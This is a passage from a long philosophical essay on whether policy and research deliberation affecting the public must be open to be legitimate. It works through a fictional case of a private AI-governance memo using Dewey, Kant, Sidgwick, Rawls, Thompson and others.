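# Must research and policy deliberation that affects the public be conducted openly to be legitimate?

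## What makes a deliberation public, open or legitimate

In political philosophy, publicity is the openness of a law, decision or piece of reasoning to public knowledge. Philosophers, lawyers and political scientists have long disagreed about how much of it a legitimate government needs. Almost no one defends secret laws. The harder dispute is about deliberation, the exchange and weighing of reasons before a decision or research conclusion. Much of the deliberation behind public policy happens in private drafts, closed meetings and confidential advice, and the public gets a finished text. Some people think this makes the text less legitimate, while others think the public is entitled only to the text, perhaps with the reasons for it.

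Suppose that five researchers at a non-profit spend a winter discussing which rule for AI companies a government should press for first. They reject a licensing scheme as politically hopeless and settle on a modest rule that companies should state who inside the firm has the power to stop a model's release. In March they send a four-page memo to one person, an adviser to the minister for digital affairs. The adviser likes it and passes a paragraph to the officials negotiating an international reporting framework, a list of questions for companies to answer. When governments publish the framework in November, one question repeats the researchers' sentence nearly word for word, without naming them. The case is fictional, but a co-founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, describes private memos of this kind in *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026).

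In this chain, the framework was public because anyone can download it. The memo could also be called public, because it dealt with something that affects a great many people. And the adviser, who showed the memo to only three colleagues, was acting for a public authority throughout.

### The senses of "public"

The Hedgehog Review (2014) noted that "public" is now used to mean "open" and that hardly anyone examines this usage. In *Rethinking the Public Sphere*, the philosopher Nancy Fraser (1990) identified four meanings of "public": related to the state, accessible to everyone, of concern to everyone, and pertaining to a common good. The framework is public in all four senses if the governments drafted it well. The adviser's work was related to the state and of concern to everyone, but almost no one had access to it.

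The social theorist Jeff Weintraub, in a 1997 essay on the public/private distinction, traced most of this variety to two contrasts. The first is between what is hidden and what is visible, and the second is between what matters only to an individual and what affects the interests of a whole group. A state is public in the second sense because it acts in everyone's name, however much or little of it people can see. Susen (2011), in *Critical Notes on Habermas's Theory of the Public Sphere*, makes the same point about sovereignty, which is public by definition but which states, including liberal democracies, exercise partly through concealed structures. He also distinguishes visibility from access. A process can be in full view and still closed to participation, as when people in the gallery of a parliament can watch the proceedings but not speak.

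A matter can be public because people can see it or because it affects them, and neither implies the other. A film star's divorce is highly visible but concerns two people. Modern democracies deliberately keep each citizen's vote secret, even though it concerns the whole country. The move away from open voting set off a long argument in the nineteenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Publicity* (2005). Someone who argues that a discussion must be visible to the public because it affects the public is therefore using the word in two senses. The conclusion might still be right, but it needs a further premise.

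### From concern to visibility

The American pragmatist John Dewey gave the classic account of what makes something a public concern. The sociologist Craig Calhoun (2024) presents it as a direct answer to the journalist Walter Lippmann, who had challenged the idea that democracy must rely on the public. In *Search for the Public*, the opening chapter of *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), Dewey starts from the fact that some acts have consequences for people who took no part in them. A conversation between A and B is private if it affects only them, but it "acquires a public capacity" if it affects many others, whether the speakers are a king and his prime minister or merchants planning to monopolise a market. For Dewey, the public is everyone affected by such indirect consequences so seriously that somebody ought to look after those consequences systematically, and officials are the people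 who do so.

His example is the blood feud. An injury and the revenge for it at first concerned only two people. Then relatives joined in, the quarrel lasted for generations, and whole families who had done nothing suffered. Once people recognised that harm, they had a common interest in containing it, and they set up rules and guardians to do so.

By Dewey's standard, the researchers' winter discussions were public business if the new question changes what companies do, even though none of the researchers held office. This condition is awkward for a rule about openness, which has to tell people what to do beforehand. Most memos to advisers change nothing, and in January the five researchers could not know whether theirs would. Dewey's formula applies when people *find* that consequences have spread, which may be years after the conversation is over.

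A second gap in Dewey's definition is that it does not require the king and his minister to hold their conversation openly, even though it is of public importance. Dewey addresses visibility later in the book, in the chapter *Search for the Great Community*, where he argues that a public cannot exist without "full publicity" about every consequence that bears on it. He reasons that people scattered across a country may all suffer from the same thing without knowing it. Until they can see the effects and trace them to a source, they cannot define an interest or act on it, so they are not yet a public in any useful sense.

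This is a good argument, but it is about making consequences visible. People who live downstream of a factory need to know what is in the river. It is less clear that they need the minutes of the meeting where the directors chose the cheaper filter. Dewey also calls for free social inquiry and free distribution of "its conclusions", which again concerns results. He comes closer to addressing the proceedings when he says that a scientific conclusion counts as science only in connection with the method that produced it. A reader who finds the framework's question about stopping a release, with no account of why it is there, has a conclusion without its method. Dewey's point supports publishing the reasoning behind the question, but not admitting the public to the deliberation.

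A different argument for openness starts from Fraser's observation that "of concern to everyone" is ambiguous. It can mean what an outside observer would judge to affect everyone, or what the participants themselves recognise as a common concern. She argues that in a self-governing public only the participants can decide what is of common concern, and that they do so by arguing about it. In her example, most people regarded domestic violence as a private matter between a small number of couples, until feminists organised and, after years of argument, made it a common concern. If people settle what is public in this way, they need the chance to argue that a given discussion concerns them, which they cannot do if they don't know the discussion exists.

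*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) offers a way to say how much visibility that requires. A secret is shallow if outsiders know that someone is withholding something but not what it is, and deep if they have no idea that there is anything to know. Pozen applies the distinction to governments, but he takes it from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who devised it for disputes between private parties, so it applies easily enough to a non-profit organisation. The researchers' memo was a deep secret. Had the ministry kept a public register with the line "March: memo received on the reporting framework", the memo's content would have been a shallow secret, and a journalist or a rival organisation could have asked for it. Fraser's argument is enough on its own to count against deep secrets about matters that might concern everyone. To show that proceedings must be open, so that outsiders can watch the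 deliberation or read a record of it, a defender of openness must also argue that watching makes the outcome better, that people have a right to watch, or that nobody should trust an account of the reasons given afterwards.

### Two kinds of legitimacy

"Legitimate", like "public", has more than one meaning. Dewey distinguishes the *de facto* question of how political institutions behave from the *de jure* question of "by what right" they do so, and he thinks nobody who studies politics can avoid the second question for long. Normative legitimacy concerns that second question. A person or body has it when they have the right to decide, or when what they decide deserves acceptance. A decision has perceived legitimacy when the people affected accept it as rightful, which surveys and experiments can measure.

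A poll in which four out of five people approved of the new framework would establish its perceived legitimacy, but not whether five unelected researchers should have been able to write part of it through a private channel. Conversely, a court can have every right to decide a case and still issue a judgment that most of the country resents.

The gap matters in practice because an organisation can influence perception directly. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) describe technology companies using democratic language to gain legitimacy. Anthropic, for instance, recruited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude. Cohen and Suzor do not dismiss such exercises, but they cite interview research in which commercial labs tended to consult the public quickly and on narrow points, and seldom on how to define the problem or what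 to put on the agenda. Participants may come away satisfied while the company keeps all the control it had before. Cohen and Suzor propose contestability as the remedy, meaning that outsiders can organise, obtain independent information and challenge a decision that does not serve the public interest. Contestability depends to some extent on visibility, since people can hardly challenge what they cannot see, but visibility alone does not provide it.

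Perceived legitimacy still matters to normative legitimacy. A government that nobody accepts cannot do much good, and many philosophers tie the right to rule to what people *would* accept under better conditions. Kant's publicity test holds that a principle affecting other people's rights is wrong if it is incompatible with publicity. On the usual reading, the test refers to an ideal and rational public. A survey of actual people can inform a judgement about what people would accept under better conditions, but it does not settle it.

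### Why research raises the question

Questions of legitimacy usually arise about those who can coerce. A legislature can fine people and an army can shoot them, but a research organisation can only publish or write letters. Fraser distinguishes strong publics, such as sovereign parliaments, which form opinions and make binding decisions, from weak publics, which only form opinions. Researchers look like a weak public at most. One could argue that, like a citizen who writes to her representative, they owe no one an account of their private discussions, and that only the minister is accountable for what the minister signs.

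Researchers can narrow a minister's options before the minister chooses, which this argument overlooks despite its considerable merit. Suppose researchers discuss five workable rules but present only three to the minister's adviser, leaving out a licensing scheme. The researchers have bound nobody, and the adviser chooses freely among the three, but the licensing scheme has been ruled out without any official considering it. The researchers have more influence when the adviser has less time and receives fewer other memos. If thirty organisations write to the ministry about the same framework, another will probably raise a discarded option, but if only one writes, the option may not come up again.

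Dewey made a more general version of this point. He argued that theories of what the state is for change the facts of politics, because legislators and judges hold and apply them. This is particularly true of strategy research, which asks what goals and courses of action a field or government should pursue. A chemist's finding about a compound's boiling point may change policy, but it doesn't change the boiling point. By contrast, a finding that licensing is politically hopeless can help make it hopeless if enough potential supporters believe the finding.

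So research without authority can still have power over what those with authority consider. That power probably doesn't need the same kind of justification as a legislature's, but it seems to need some.

### A grid for describing openness

People who argue about whether a process is "open" are often talking about different parts of it. Any deliberation, in a ministry or a research group, has six stages that outsiders might or might not see:

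- the agenda, or which question the participants take up;
- the membership, or who takes part;
- the evidence that they consult;
- the discussion itself;
- the decision or conclusion;
- the reasons that they give for it.

The discussion and the reasons are separate stages because what people say to justify a conclusion may differ from what persuaded them.

Each stage can vary in who sees it, when, and in how much detail. These three settings condense Pozen's classification of secrets by how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon. The audience can be a single auditor, a parliamentary committee or the whole world. It can watch live, read a record the next morning, or wait thirty years for an archive to open. It can learn only that a meeting took place, read a summary, or get a transcript with names. Pozen insists that the space between full disclosure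 and complete opacity is much larger than people commonly realise, and varying three settings across six stages does allow many combinations.

Here is the grid for the researchers' memo.

| Stage | Who sees it | When | In how much detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda: which rule to press for first | The staff | From the start | Fully; the adviser can infer it from the memo |
| Membership | The staff; the adviser | The adviser in March | The adviser gets two signatures out of five names |
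| Evidence | The staff; the adviser | The adviser in March | The adviser gets the sources cited, without the interviews behind them |
| Discussion | The staff | As it happens | Everything for those in the room; no minutes exist |
| Decision | The staff; the adviser; everyone | The adviser in March, everyone in November | The adviser gets four pages, everyone else one sentence |
| Reasons | The staff; the adviser | The adviser in March | The adviser gets a page; the public gets nothing |

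"Everyone" appears in only one row, and even there a member of the public who reads the sentence cannot tell whose conclusion it was. The adviser learns much more, but not that the group considered licensing and dropped it, because the memo mentions only the options the group kept.

A complete description would need a second grid for the officials who negotiated the framework. The two grids would overlap, because the researchers' decision became an item on the officials' agenda. A closed stage in one organisation can therefore affect a process elsewhere that looks fairly open. A journalist with a transcript of every negotiating session still wouldn't see how that item came to be on the agenda.

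The grid also makes some common phrases more precise. A "published result" means everyone can see the decision, but possibly nothing else. "Published reasons" means they can also see the justification. "Open proceedings" means they can also see the discussion, live or in a record, and usually the membership and the evidence.

### Three positions

On one view, deliberation must be open to be legitimate. The political theorist Jan-Werner Müller recounts a well-known history, which he notes is contested. In it, the monarchs of the old regime displayed their power to the people but hid the secrets of ruling, until a critical public emerged in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries and demanded that rulers justify their power. Defenders of open proceedings think this demand is unmet as long as those in power can choose which part of their thinking to show. Only someone who sees the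 discussion can tell that licensing was ever a possibility. In the case of the memo, the researchers would keep a record of the winter's meetings and let outsiders read it, and the ministry would do the same.

Others hold that published reasons suffice. To demand that power justify itself is, literally, to demand a justification, which people can judge on its merits wherever it was devised. A sound argument is still sound if an earlier private draft of it was bad. On this view, the organisation should publish its memo, the ministry should explain why it adopted the sentence, and the winter's conversations can stay private. This position is hard to defend if published reasons regularly differ from the ones that persuaded the participants, or if the options the participants left out mattered more than the ones they defended.

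Some people think that closed deliberation can be legitimate and is sometimes better than open deliberation. They argue that without an audience, people can more easily try out an idea they half believe, concede a point to an opponent, or admit that they do not know. This is partly an empirical claim about how people talk, and it could be false, or true only in some settings. Defenders of closed deliberation also have to explain who checks what happens inside. Many of them hold that published reasons suffice, so the discussion can be closed if the result is explained afterward. A further position is that in some cases even the reasons should stay secret, for instance when they contain information that would help an attacker. Someone who holds that open proceedings are always necessary has to reject both positions.

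## Whether secrecy can itself be publicly justified

A government can keep a secret and still say openly why it keeps secrets of that kind. A police force can tell the public that it pays informants without naming them. If private drafts and confidential advice work the same way, defenders of closed deliberation can reply that the public can judge the practice without seeing the particular memo. One way to examine this reply is Immanuel Kant's publicity test, which he proposed in an appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795).

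### Kant's publicity test

Kant's test applies to maxims, the principles on which people act. A maxim usually combines a situation, an act and a purpose, as in "when keeping a treaty becomes expensive, I will break it to save money". A maxim that affects other people's rights fails the test if announcing it would defeat the person's own purpose or inevitably provoke everyone to resist. Kant thought universal resistance could be that predictable only if the maxim threatened everyone with injustice.

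Kant gives the example of a small state whose position splits the territory of a larger one. If the larger state announced that it felt entitled to absorb such neighbours, the small states would quickly unite, or other powers would fight over them. The plan works only if nobody knows the principle behind it, and Kant takes that as a sign that the principle is unjust.

The test can show that a maxim is wrong but not that it is right, because people with overwhelming power have no need to hide what they intend. Kant notes that a ruler whom nobody can resist may announce that he will execute the leaders of any rebellion, and lose nothing by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the stronger a despot is, the more maxims he can safely publish. An AI company on which a government depended for its computing could likewise announce that it meant to write its own reporting rules,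 and the government might have to let it.

The test is also hypothetical. The maxim must be able to survive disclosure, but nobody has to disclose it, the action, or the actor's real motives. A ministry could therefore pass the test while deliberating entirely in secret. It would also be judging its own proposal, since the officials who want to act would be the ones imagining how an ideal public would respond. David Luban, in *The Publicity Principle* (1996), suggests that the best way to get policies that could withstand publicity is to make it more likely that they will have to. This is a reason for actual openness, but its strength depends on how officials behave when they expect an audience, which can't be determined from Kant's test.

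### Sidgwick's secret morality

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that it may be right to do in secret what would be wrong "in the face of the world". He was a utilitarian, so he held that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness overall.

Sidgwick's main example is lying. Suppose a few lies, in unusual cases, do more good than harm. If everyone came to believe such lies were permissible, the general feeling against lying would decay, people would lie in cases where it did damage, and the benefit would disappear. Universal celibacy would also be a disaster, according to Sidgwick, but society can approve of celibacy openly because people do not lose the inclination to marry when they learn that they needn't. So his argument for secrecy covers only practices that would spread if people knew they were allowed.

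Sidgwick added that the opinion that secrecy can make an action right should "itself be kept comparatively secret". Luban calls this "conspiratorial utilitarianism". It is bad enough for an elite to govern by a doctrine it does not share with the governed, but Sidgwick's elite also conceals that it is keeping a secret.

The five strategy researchers who wrote to the minister's adviser might believe that private memos do good as long as only a few careful groups send them, and that memos would become useless if every trade association learned how receptive the adviser was. They would then have Sidgwick's reason to keep both their memo and the fact that memos work secret.

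Many philosophers have thought that a morality that must be kept secret is not a morality. Kurt Baier called "esoteric morality" a contradiction in terms. Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, defends Sidgwick's opposing view. He distinguishes three requirements that critics might impose on a moral theory. The mildest is that the theory must never require everyone to disbelieve it, and a stricter one is that it must never require anyone to disbelieve it. The strictest, which comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, is that everyone must be able to accept the theory and acknowledge it to one another. Eggleston thinks that even the most plausible of these begs the question and demands too much. In response to Baier, he cites Samuel Scheffler's point that even if morality must be public by definition, people can still ask whether they should follow morality or the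 secret utilitarian principle.

Eggleston may well be right about moral theories, since a theory could be true even if it were harmful to teach. But legitimacy involves a claim that one person makes on others. A minister who says "I have the right to decide this for you" is addressing the people who have to live with the decision, and it is hard to see how they could be obliged to accept a claim whose basis the minister must conceal from them. One can therefore accept Eggleston's argument about ethics and still reject Sidgwick's doctrine as a basis for public authority.

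Luban's reply is more practical: we have no reason to assume that leaders are wiser than the public. He contrasts Kant's Enlightenment trust in ordinary people's judgement with an older view, which he finds in Plato and Machiavelli, that governments need lies and secrecy. Sidgwick's version depends on an "enlightened few" who know better than the public when an exception will do good. Luban grants that the wise are few, and adds that "the leaders are few; but it hardly follows that the leaders are wise". In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says we would need reason to believe that the leaders know *better*, and would have to look at how they got their positions to find out. If the selection is close to random, or works against wise people, then the public's foolishness is no argument for secrecy, because the leaders are no less foolish.

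For the researchers, this means asking who hired them, who pays them and whether their earlier political forecasts came true. Their expertise in machine learning is some evidence that they understand how a company could stop a model's release. It is much weaker evidence that they can predict which laws a parliament will pass, and they dropped the licensing scheme based on such a prediction. Secrecy also makes it harder to assemble a track record, because outsiders can't score forecasts they never saw.

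### How general should the maxim be?

The standard counterexample to Kant's publicity test is a surprise police raid. Suppose a state plans to raid a local mafia on a particular Tuesday. If it published a maxim that included the date, the suspects would leave before the raid, so the maxim fails the test. Yet almost nobody thinks the raid is unjust. The police could instead publish the maxim "we may raid suspected criminals without warning" without undermining the raid, so that maxim passes.

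Luban observed that, in general, the more specific a maxim is, the more likely publishing it will defeat its purpose. Kant does not say how specific a maxim should be. His test forbids surprise raids if maxims must include every detail, but it forbids almost nothing if they can be as vague as one likes.

Here are three maxims that all describe what the researchers did in March:

- We will send this memo to this adviser and tell nobody else.
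- People outside government may give officials confidential advice on policies under discussion.
- Anyone may influence officials in private when it serves a good end.

The maxim about this particular memo automatically fails the publicity test, because announcing a private memo ends its privacy. A civil servant's confidential letter reporting fraud would fail for the same reason, so the failure is not evidence either way about whether this memo was acceptable.

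A government could publish the maxim about confidential advice, and officials would still receive the advice. Publication would also lead people to ask useful questions, such as whether a company that has to answer the framework's questions may use the same channel, and whether the adviser reads memos from strangers. The actual rule may be "the adviser reads confidential memos from people she already knows". Kant's test is useful at this level of detail, because everyone she does not know would have grounds to object, and a ministry that would be embarrassed to publish that rule would have reason to reconsider its practice.

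The maxim about good ends passes easily, but only because few people object to good ends and the maxim doesn't specify which actions it allows. A lobbyist who flatters the adviser and a researcher who exaggerates a risk would both say that it covers them. Sidgwick's doctrine can pass in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rephrases it as "any means should be deemed appropriate if they serve the utilitarian ideal", which does not mention secrecy, and concludes that an ideal public would probably not reject this version unanimously.

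Another problem is that self-defeat does not always indicate injustice. Kant treats the link as obvious, but the mafia case is a counterexample. Luban proposes that self-defeat indicates injustice only if whatever defeats the plan rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. Small states have a right to band together against a predator, but suspects have no right to flee a lawful arrest, so their flight is not evidence of whether the raid is just.

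Suppose the researchers had announced the memo, and supporters of licensing had sent the adviser good evidence that the scheme could pass. If the memo had failed because of that evidence, its success in secret depended on keeping relevant evidence from her, which counts against the secrecy. If it had failed because a company threatened to move its offices abroad unless the ministry dropped the idea, the failure would count much less against the secrecy.

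Luban's amendment makes the test more accurate but less powerful. Kant thought the test was easy to apply by reason alone. Under the amendment, someone has to decide which opposition would be justified, which is much of what the test was meant to settle. The test is still useful as a discipline, because people writing a private memo can ask before they send it who would object if they knew about it, and whether those people would have a point.

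### Rawls on public reason and public rules

Rawls used the idea of publicity in two ways, and people who cite him in support of open government sometimes rely on the wrong one. His doctrine of public reason holds that political power should be justified only by reasons that all citizens, as free and equal people, can reasonably be expected to endorse. A Christian who believes on religious grounds that abortion is wrong may live by that belief, but if she wants the law to prohibit abortion, she should argue from premises that people of other faiths or no faith can share.

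This rule governs what people say, regardless of who can hear them, so ministers could follow it in a closed meeting and members of parliament could break it on television. It may even make published reasons less informative. Critics of Rawls worry that people whose real reasons are inadmissible will offer reasons they don't believe. For example, if the five researchers cared about their rule because of a contested view about humanity's distant future, they might write a memo defending it on consumer protection grounds instead. Philosophers also disagree about how widely the restriction applies, and some limit it to constitutional essentials.

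Rawls's doctrine of public rules is more relevant to secrecy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it holds that principles of justice should meet three conditions. Their success must not depend on some people being ignorant of them. They must be definite enough, and rest on facts accessible enough, for people to know what they require. People must also be able to verify that others comply. Rawls also wants each person to know the rules and to know that everyone else knows them.

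Sidgwick's doctrine fails the condition about ignorance, and the maxim about good ends fails the condition about definiteness. The second failure suggests limiting the generality problem in Kant by stating a maxim precisely enough that a stranger could tell whether a given action falls under it. Rawls meant his conditions for the principles that govern a society's main institutions, not for something as small as a ministry's policy on incoming memos. But the reason for requiring definiteness seems to apply to both, because nobody can follow or criticise a rule if they cannot tell what it requires.

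The verification condition comes closest to requiring that people be able to watch deliberation, but it is most plausible as a condition about whether people generally comply. Anyone can see from the state of the streets that people mostly refrain from littering, without watching any particular person. Similarly, citizens could know that a ministry usually follows its published rule on confidential advice without reading the advice, as long as someone outside the ministry tracks how often it complies. Rawls therefore supports requiring a public rule and evidence of compliance, but not requiring that deliberation be open to observers.

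The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that even this was too strict. In wartime Britain, everyone was expected to "do his bit". Nobody could say exactly how much that was, and often nobody could check, yet Cohen thought it was a reasonable demand of justice. He concluded that a society can rely on good-faith efforts. A defender of closed meetings might say the same of officials. Rawls's defenders answer that determinate, verifiable rules matter more when people bear heavy burdens relative to the benefits. Something similar seems true of advice. Good faith is enough when the ministry is choosing the typeface of a form, but if officials may be dropping a policy that thousands of people want, those people have a stronger claim to know that the officials kept to the rules.

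### A public rule about secrets

In "Democratic Secrecy" (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that the conflict between secrecy and accountability "arises within the idea of the democratic process itself". Citizens can hold officials to account only if they know what the officials are doing, but citizens also vote for policies, such as undercover policing, that work only in secret. *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* finds two arguments for secrecy in Thompson. The first is that a secret can be necessary. The second is "second order publicity about first order secrecy", meaning that the rule about what may be kept secret is public and open to challenge, although the secrets are not.

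Dorota Mokrosinska argues in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026) that necessity alone is a poor justification for secrecy. The UK government refused to release the minutes of Cabinet discussions about military action in Iraq, arguing that ministers need to be able to challenge one another in private. It used a veto meant for "exceptional circumstances". The Information Commissioner, who enforces the freedom of information law, replied that the veto would apparently always apply to the most significant Cabinet proceedings, because their significance was what made them exceptional.

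Mokrosinska thinks that this is more than bad behaviour by one government. Anyone who allows secrecy once a danger passes a certain threshold will have the same kind of reason to lower the threshold when an unforeseen danger arrives, and after enough such dangers nothing remains of the rule. She therefore denies that necessity can *authorise* secrecy. Necessity can at most vindicate secrecy, in the sense that a community may look back, find that officials broke its principles, and still have no reason to wish they had acted otherwise.

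Second-order publicity avoids much of this difficulty, because citizens could examine in advance the rule that permits secrecy. Thompson and Amy Gutmann worked out such a rule in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), which Sagar quotes and then criticises in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007). Officials may keep only the details of a policy secret, and the public must know both the policy and the fact that some details are secret. Citizens decide in advance whether they accept the policy, and review the details once officials have carried it out. In Sagar's example, a government that wanted secret prisons would need public approval for having them, but would not have to discuss any particular prison.

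Kant's test requires only that officials *could* publish their principle, but Gutmann and Thompson want them to publish it and give people a real opportunity to reject it. In March, the researchers' memo would have failed this stricter test because no public rule covered it and nobody outside knew it existed. It would have passed if the ministry had announced that it accepts confidential advice, listed each item as it came in, and released the text after the framework appeared.

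Glomar responses do not fit this scheme neatly. An American agency gives one when it refuses to confirm or deny that a document requested by a citizen exists. The secret is then deep in Pozen's sense, because outsiders do not know there is anything to find. But the practice is public, and people can debate the grounds for it. For that reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Glomar responses well short of Sidgwick's position. They still violate the letter of Gutmann and Thompson's requirement that secret details should not be secretly secret, so anyone who accepts them has to settle for publicity about the category instead of about each case.

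Gutmann and Thompson treat openness as the normal condition and secrecy as an exception that needs an argument. Bruno (2017), in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, thinks this gives secrecy too small a place in a democracy. Voters, juries and protest movements all rely on it routinely. He proposes qualified duties of transparency alongside qualified permissions to close the door, and he derives both from the same three ideals:

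| Ideal | Why it requires openness | Why it permits secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | People who act for others owe them an account | Some roles need private talk, such as negotiating a coalition |
| Liberty | The public must be able to judge any restriction of basic freedoms | People may associate and plan without telling the authorities |
| Equality | Citizens must be able to find out who has unequal influence | A secret ballot protects voters who would be afraid to vote openly |

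This suggests different answers for different parts of the researchers' work. Their discussions over the winter look like ordinary free association. Bruno mentions the quiet planning behind the campaign to desegregate American buses, and it would be odd to say that those activists should have published their minutes. Once the researchers have private access to an official, however, equality is at stake. Bruno objects to the smoke-filled room because anonymous lobbyists exercise influence there for clients nobody can identify, not because the conversation is private.

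He sets three conditions for legitimate deliberation behind closed doors. There must ordinarily be a public record of who takes part. The participants must promptly publish final decisions and completed proposals. The public must also be able to discuss any major proposal before the final decision.

Bruno applies the conditions to the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that the Obama administration negotiated in confidence. Negotiators reportedly showed drafts to large corporations but not to representatives of labour. To the extent that they did not disclose this, they broke the condition about who takes part. Congress had up to ninety days to consider the finished text, with no more than twenty hours of floor debate in each chamber, and Bruno thinks this was probably long enough. He is more troubled that, while the text was still secret, Congress promised to accept or reject the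 agreement without amendments.

His account depends on how the job is described. He says that party leaders may negotiate a coalition in private because their mandate is to reach a compromise, and he concedes that someone who insists on total transparency there probably rejects that description. People will disagree about advisers' jobs in the same way. Private conversations are part of an adviser's job if she is meant to bring the minister the best ideas she can find, but a confidential memo from one group is a problem from the start if she is meant to give every affected group a fair hearing.

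### Who applies the rule?

Any rule that permits some secrets needs someone to decide which ones it covers, and this is usually the person who wants to keep them. Sagar explains why this is hard to avoid in intelligence work. Nobody can publicly weigh the harm of disclosing a document without disclosing it, so democracies leave the judgement to the executive. He writes that relying on the executive's assessment is "like asking the suspect to provide the evidence", because citizens wanted a rule out of fear that the executive would abuse secrecy.

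Gutmann and Thompson's criterion has the same problem, because officials can say that even giving their reasons would help an enemy. According to Sagar, American governments for half a century refused requests for even the most general facts about intelligence budgets, despite a constitutional requirement to account for public spending. If citizens insist on reasons, officials may give ones so general that they could justify keeping anything secret.

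Sagar argues that having someone else apply the rule, perhaps a court or a legislative committee, would only recreate the problem. A committee that works in secret would most likely settle disagreements by majority vote. A majority from the governing party may protect the government, while one from the opposition may use what it knows for partisan advantage, and citizens cannot tell whether either is happening. Sagar concludes that the public lacks a good reason to trust such committees, though not that they always fail. This conclusion seems too strong as a general rule, since people often have indirect evidence about an overseer, such as how often it rules against the government.

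Another reply, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham, is to judge the secret-keepers afterwards. Bentham reasoned that disclosure eventually stops being harmful, while the benefit of public scrutiny lasts indefinitely. But someone has to declare that the harm has ended, and in intelligence that is again the executive. A new government may be no more willing than the old one to release the papers if they would embarrass its own side.

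One can also answer that the objection would rule out even the secrets nearly everyone accepts, since somebody has to identify those too. Sagar himself says that citizens who authorised secrecy because some information needs protection cannot consistently dismiss every claim that a particular item needs it.

His argument is about intelligence, and he notes that other kinds of policy secrecy are easier to examine in retrospect. Confidential policy advice is much easier, because after governments publish the reporting framework in November, the adviser can hardly say that lives depend on hiding a memo from March. The ministry could adopt a rule that it releases all such memos six months after the decision they concern. It would set the date before knowing which memos would be embarrassing, so the adviser would not have to judge her own case each time. She could still fail to register a memo,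 and the rule would need a safeguard against that. The rule might also make the next group of researchers more guarded in what they write, which would be a real drawback if candour was the reason for confidentiality.

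## What a published result leaves out

If a ministry released every confidential memo six months after a decision, outsiders would learn far more than they usually do. Officials more often publish the decision, perhaps with a page of reasons, and regard the process as public from then on. The minister's adviser could take this view of the reporting framework because anyone can download it, and anyone who dislikes the question about stopping a model's release can write to a newspaper.

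Whether she is right depends on why people want openness. Writers on the subject give four main reasons it might make a decision legitimate. Decision-makers may owe a justification to the people they affect, and they may behave better if they have to answer for what they did. People who would lose from a decision can object before it is final, and outsiders can find mistakes in it. These reasons call for different kinds of openness.

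### Justification to the people affected

Deliberative democrats think a decision gets its legitimacy from the reasons citizens can give one another for it, and that counting votes is not enough. The philosopher Joshua Cohen made this idea into a definition, by which a decision is legitimate if and only if free and equal people, exchanging reasons, could all agree to it (quoted in Uhrenfeldt, 2019, *Deliberative Democracy and the Secret Ballot*).

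Read literally, this standard of legitimacy requires only that free and equal people could agree to an outcome, even if nobody actually does, so a minister working alone might produce one that qualifies. To check this, people need the outcome and the best reasons for it. Publishing only the result would not be enough, because people would have no reasons to judge. A transcript of the deliberation would add little, because the test is whether free and equal people could accept the reasons, whoever first thought of them.

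Political decisions bind everyone, so Bernard Manin, as Uhrenfeldt reports his view, holds that their legitimacy should come from the deliberation of all. Publishing the reasons afterwards cannot meet that standard, and neither can open proceedings, because people who watch a meeting on a screen are not deliberating in it. Millions of people cannot hold one discussion either, so the most workable reading is that the public should argue about the question before the decision is made. Companies, newspapers and campaigners could have had that argument about the framework over the summer if they had known that governments were negotiating it and which rules they were considering.

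For Jürgen Habermas, the way people reach a decision is part of what makes it right. In *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity*, Pitseys groups him with theorists who judge whether a decision is correct by the conditions of a true deliberation. Participants should give way only to the better argument. Readers can't tell from a finished text whether they did, since an honest exchange and one side's threat to leave could produce the same paragraph. In an encyclopaedia article on the public sphere, written in 1964, Habermas accordingly wanted publicity to govern the internal structure of politically active organisations as well as their dealings with the state.

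Applied in full, that would open the researchers' winter meetings to outsiders, along with the meetings of every campaign group and trade union. Bruno's example of the activists who quietly planned the desegregation of buses is a good reason to hesitate. But Habermas identifies something that Cohen's formula, read literally, misses. If it matters how people were persuaded, printed reasons are at best indirect evidence of how that happened.

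### Accountability

Jeremy Bentham called secrecy "an instrument of conspiracy", in a line that the quotations site WIST traces to his essay "On Publicity". Tyler's *Jeremy Bentham on open government and privacy* opens with Bentham's remark that tyranny would disappear from the earth if people could know enough about it. Bentham wanted the public to judge what rulers do. John Stuart Mill added, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), that merely having to account for their conduct gives people a strong reason to behave in ways they can decently account for.

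Mill applied this even to voters. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he argues that a voter has a duty to consider the public interest and should therefore vote "under the eye and criticism of the public". He thought that voters should also answer to people without a vote, who in his day included all women. He wanted others to see how each named person voted, but did not ask that they see how the voter reached the decision.

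So accountability requires that people be able to trace a decision to somebody. The framework's question about stopping a release doesn't meet that requirement, because no name is attached to it. Mill's inducement also works only on people who expect to be questioned, and the five researchers had no reason to expect that.

Naming the people responsible for the sentence and publishing their reasons would help a great deal. But a clever person can still give a plausible account of a decision made for bad reasons. Someone must be able to compare the account with what happened, though this could be an auditor with access to the files.

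Bentham himself saw that it matters who is watching, and he favoured secret ballots wherever open voting would expose voters to an interest opposed to the public's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends his worry to parliaments, where open votes let lobbyists see which members to press. If the ministry had let observers into the negotiations on the framework, the companies that would have to answer its questions could have afforded to send someone every day, but a charity with two employees could not have.

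### Inclusion and error correction

In 1955 Cook County Hospital in Chicago had to choose between expanding its main building and opening a second one elsewhere. Its experts considered parking, the cost of keeping advanced equipment in one place, and the distance that poorer patients had to travel. They recommended a second branch, and the hospital agreed. Spokespeople for the city's African American community then objected for a reason the experts had never considered. The public hospital was racially integrated, and a branch in the chosen area would undermine a planned campaign to make the private hospitals there integrate too.

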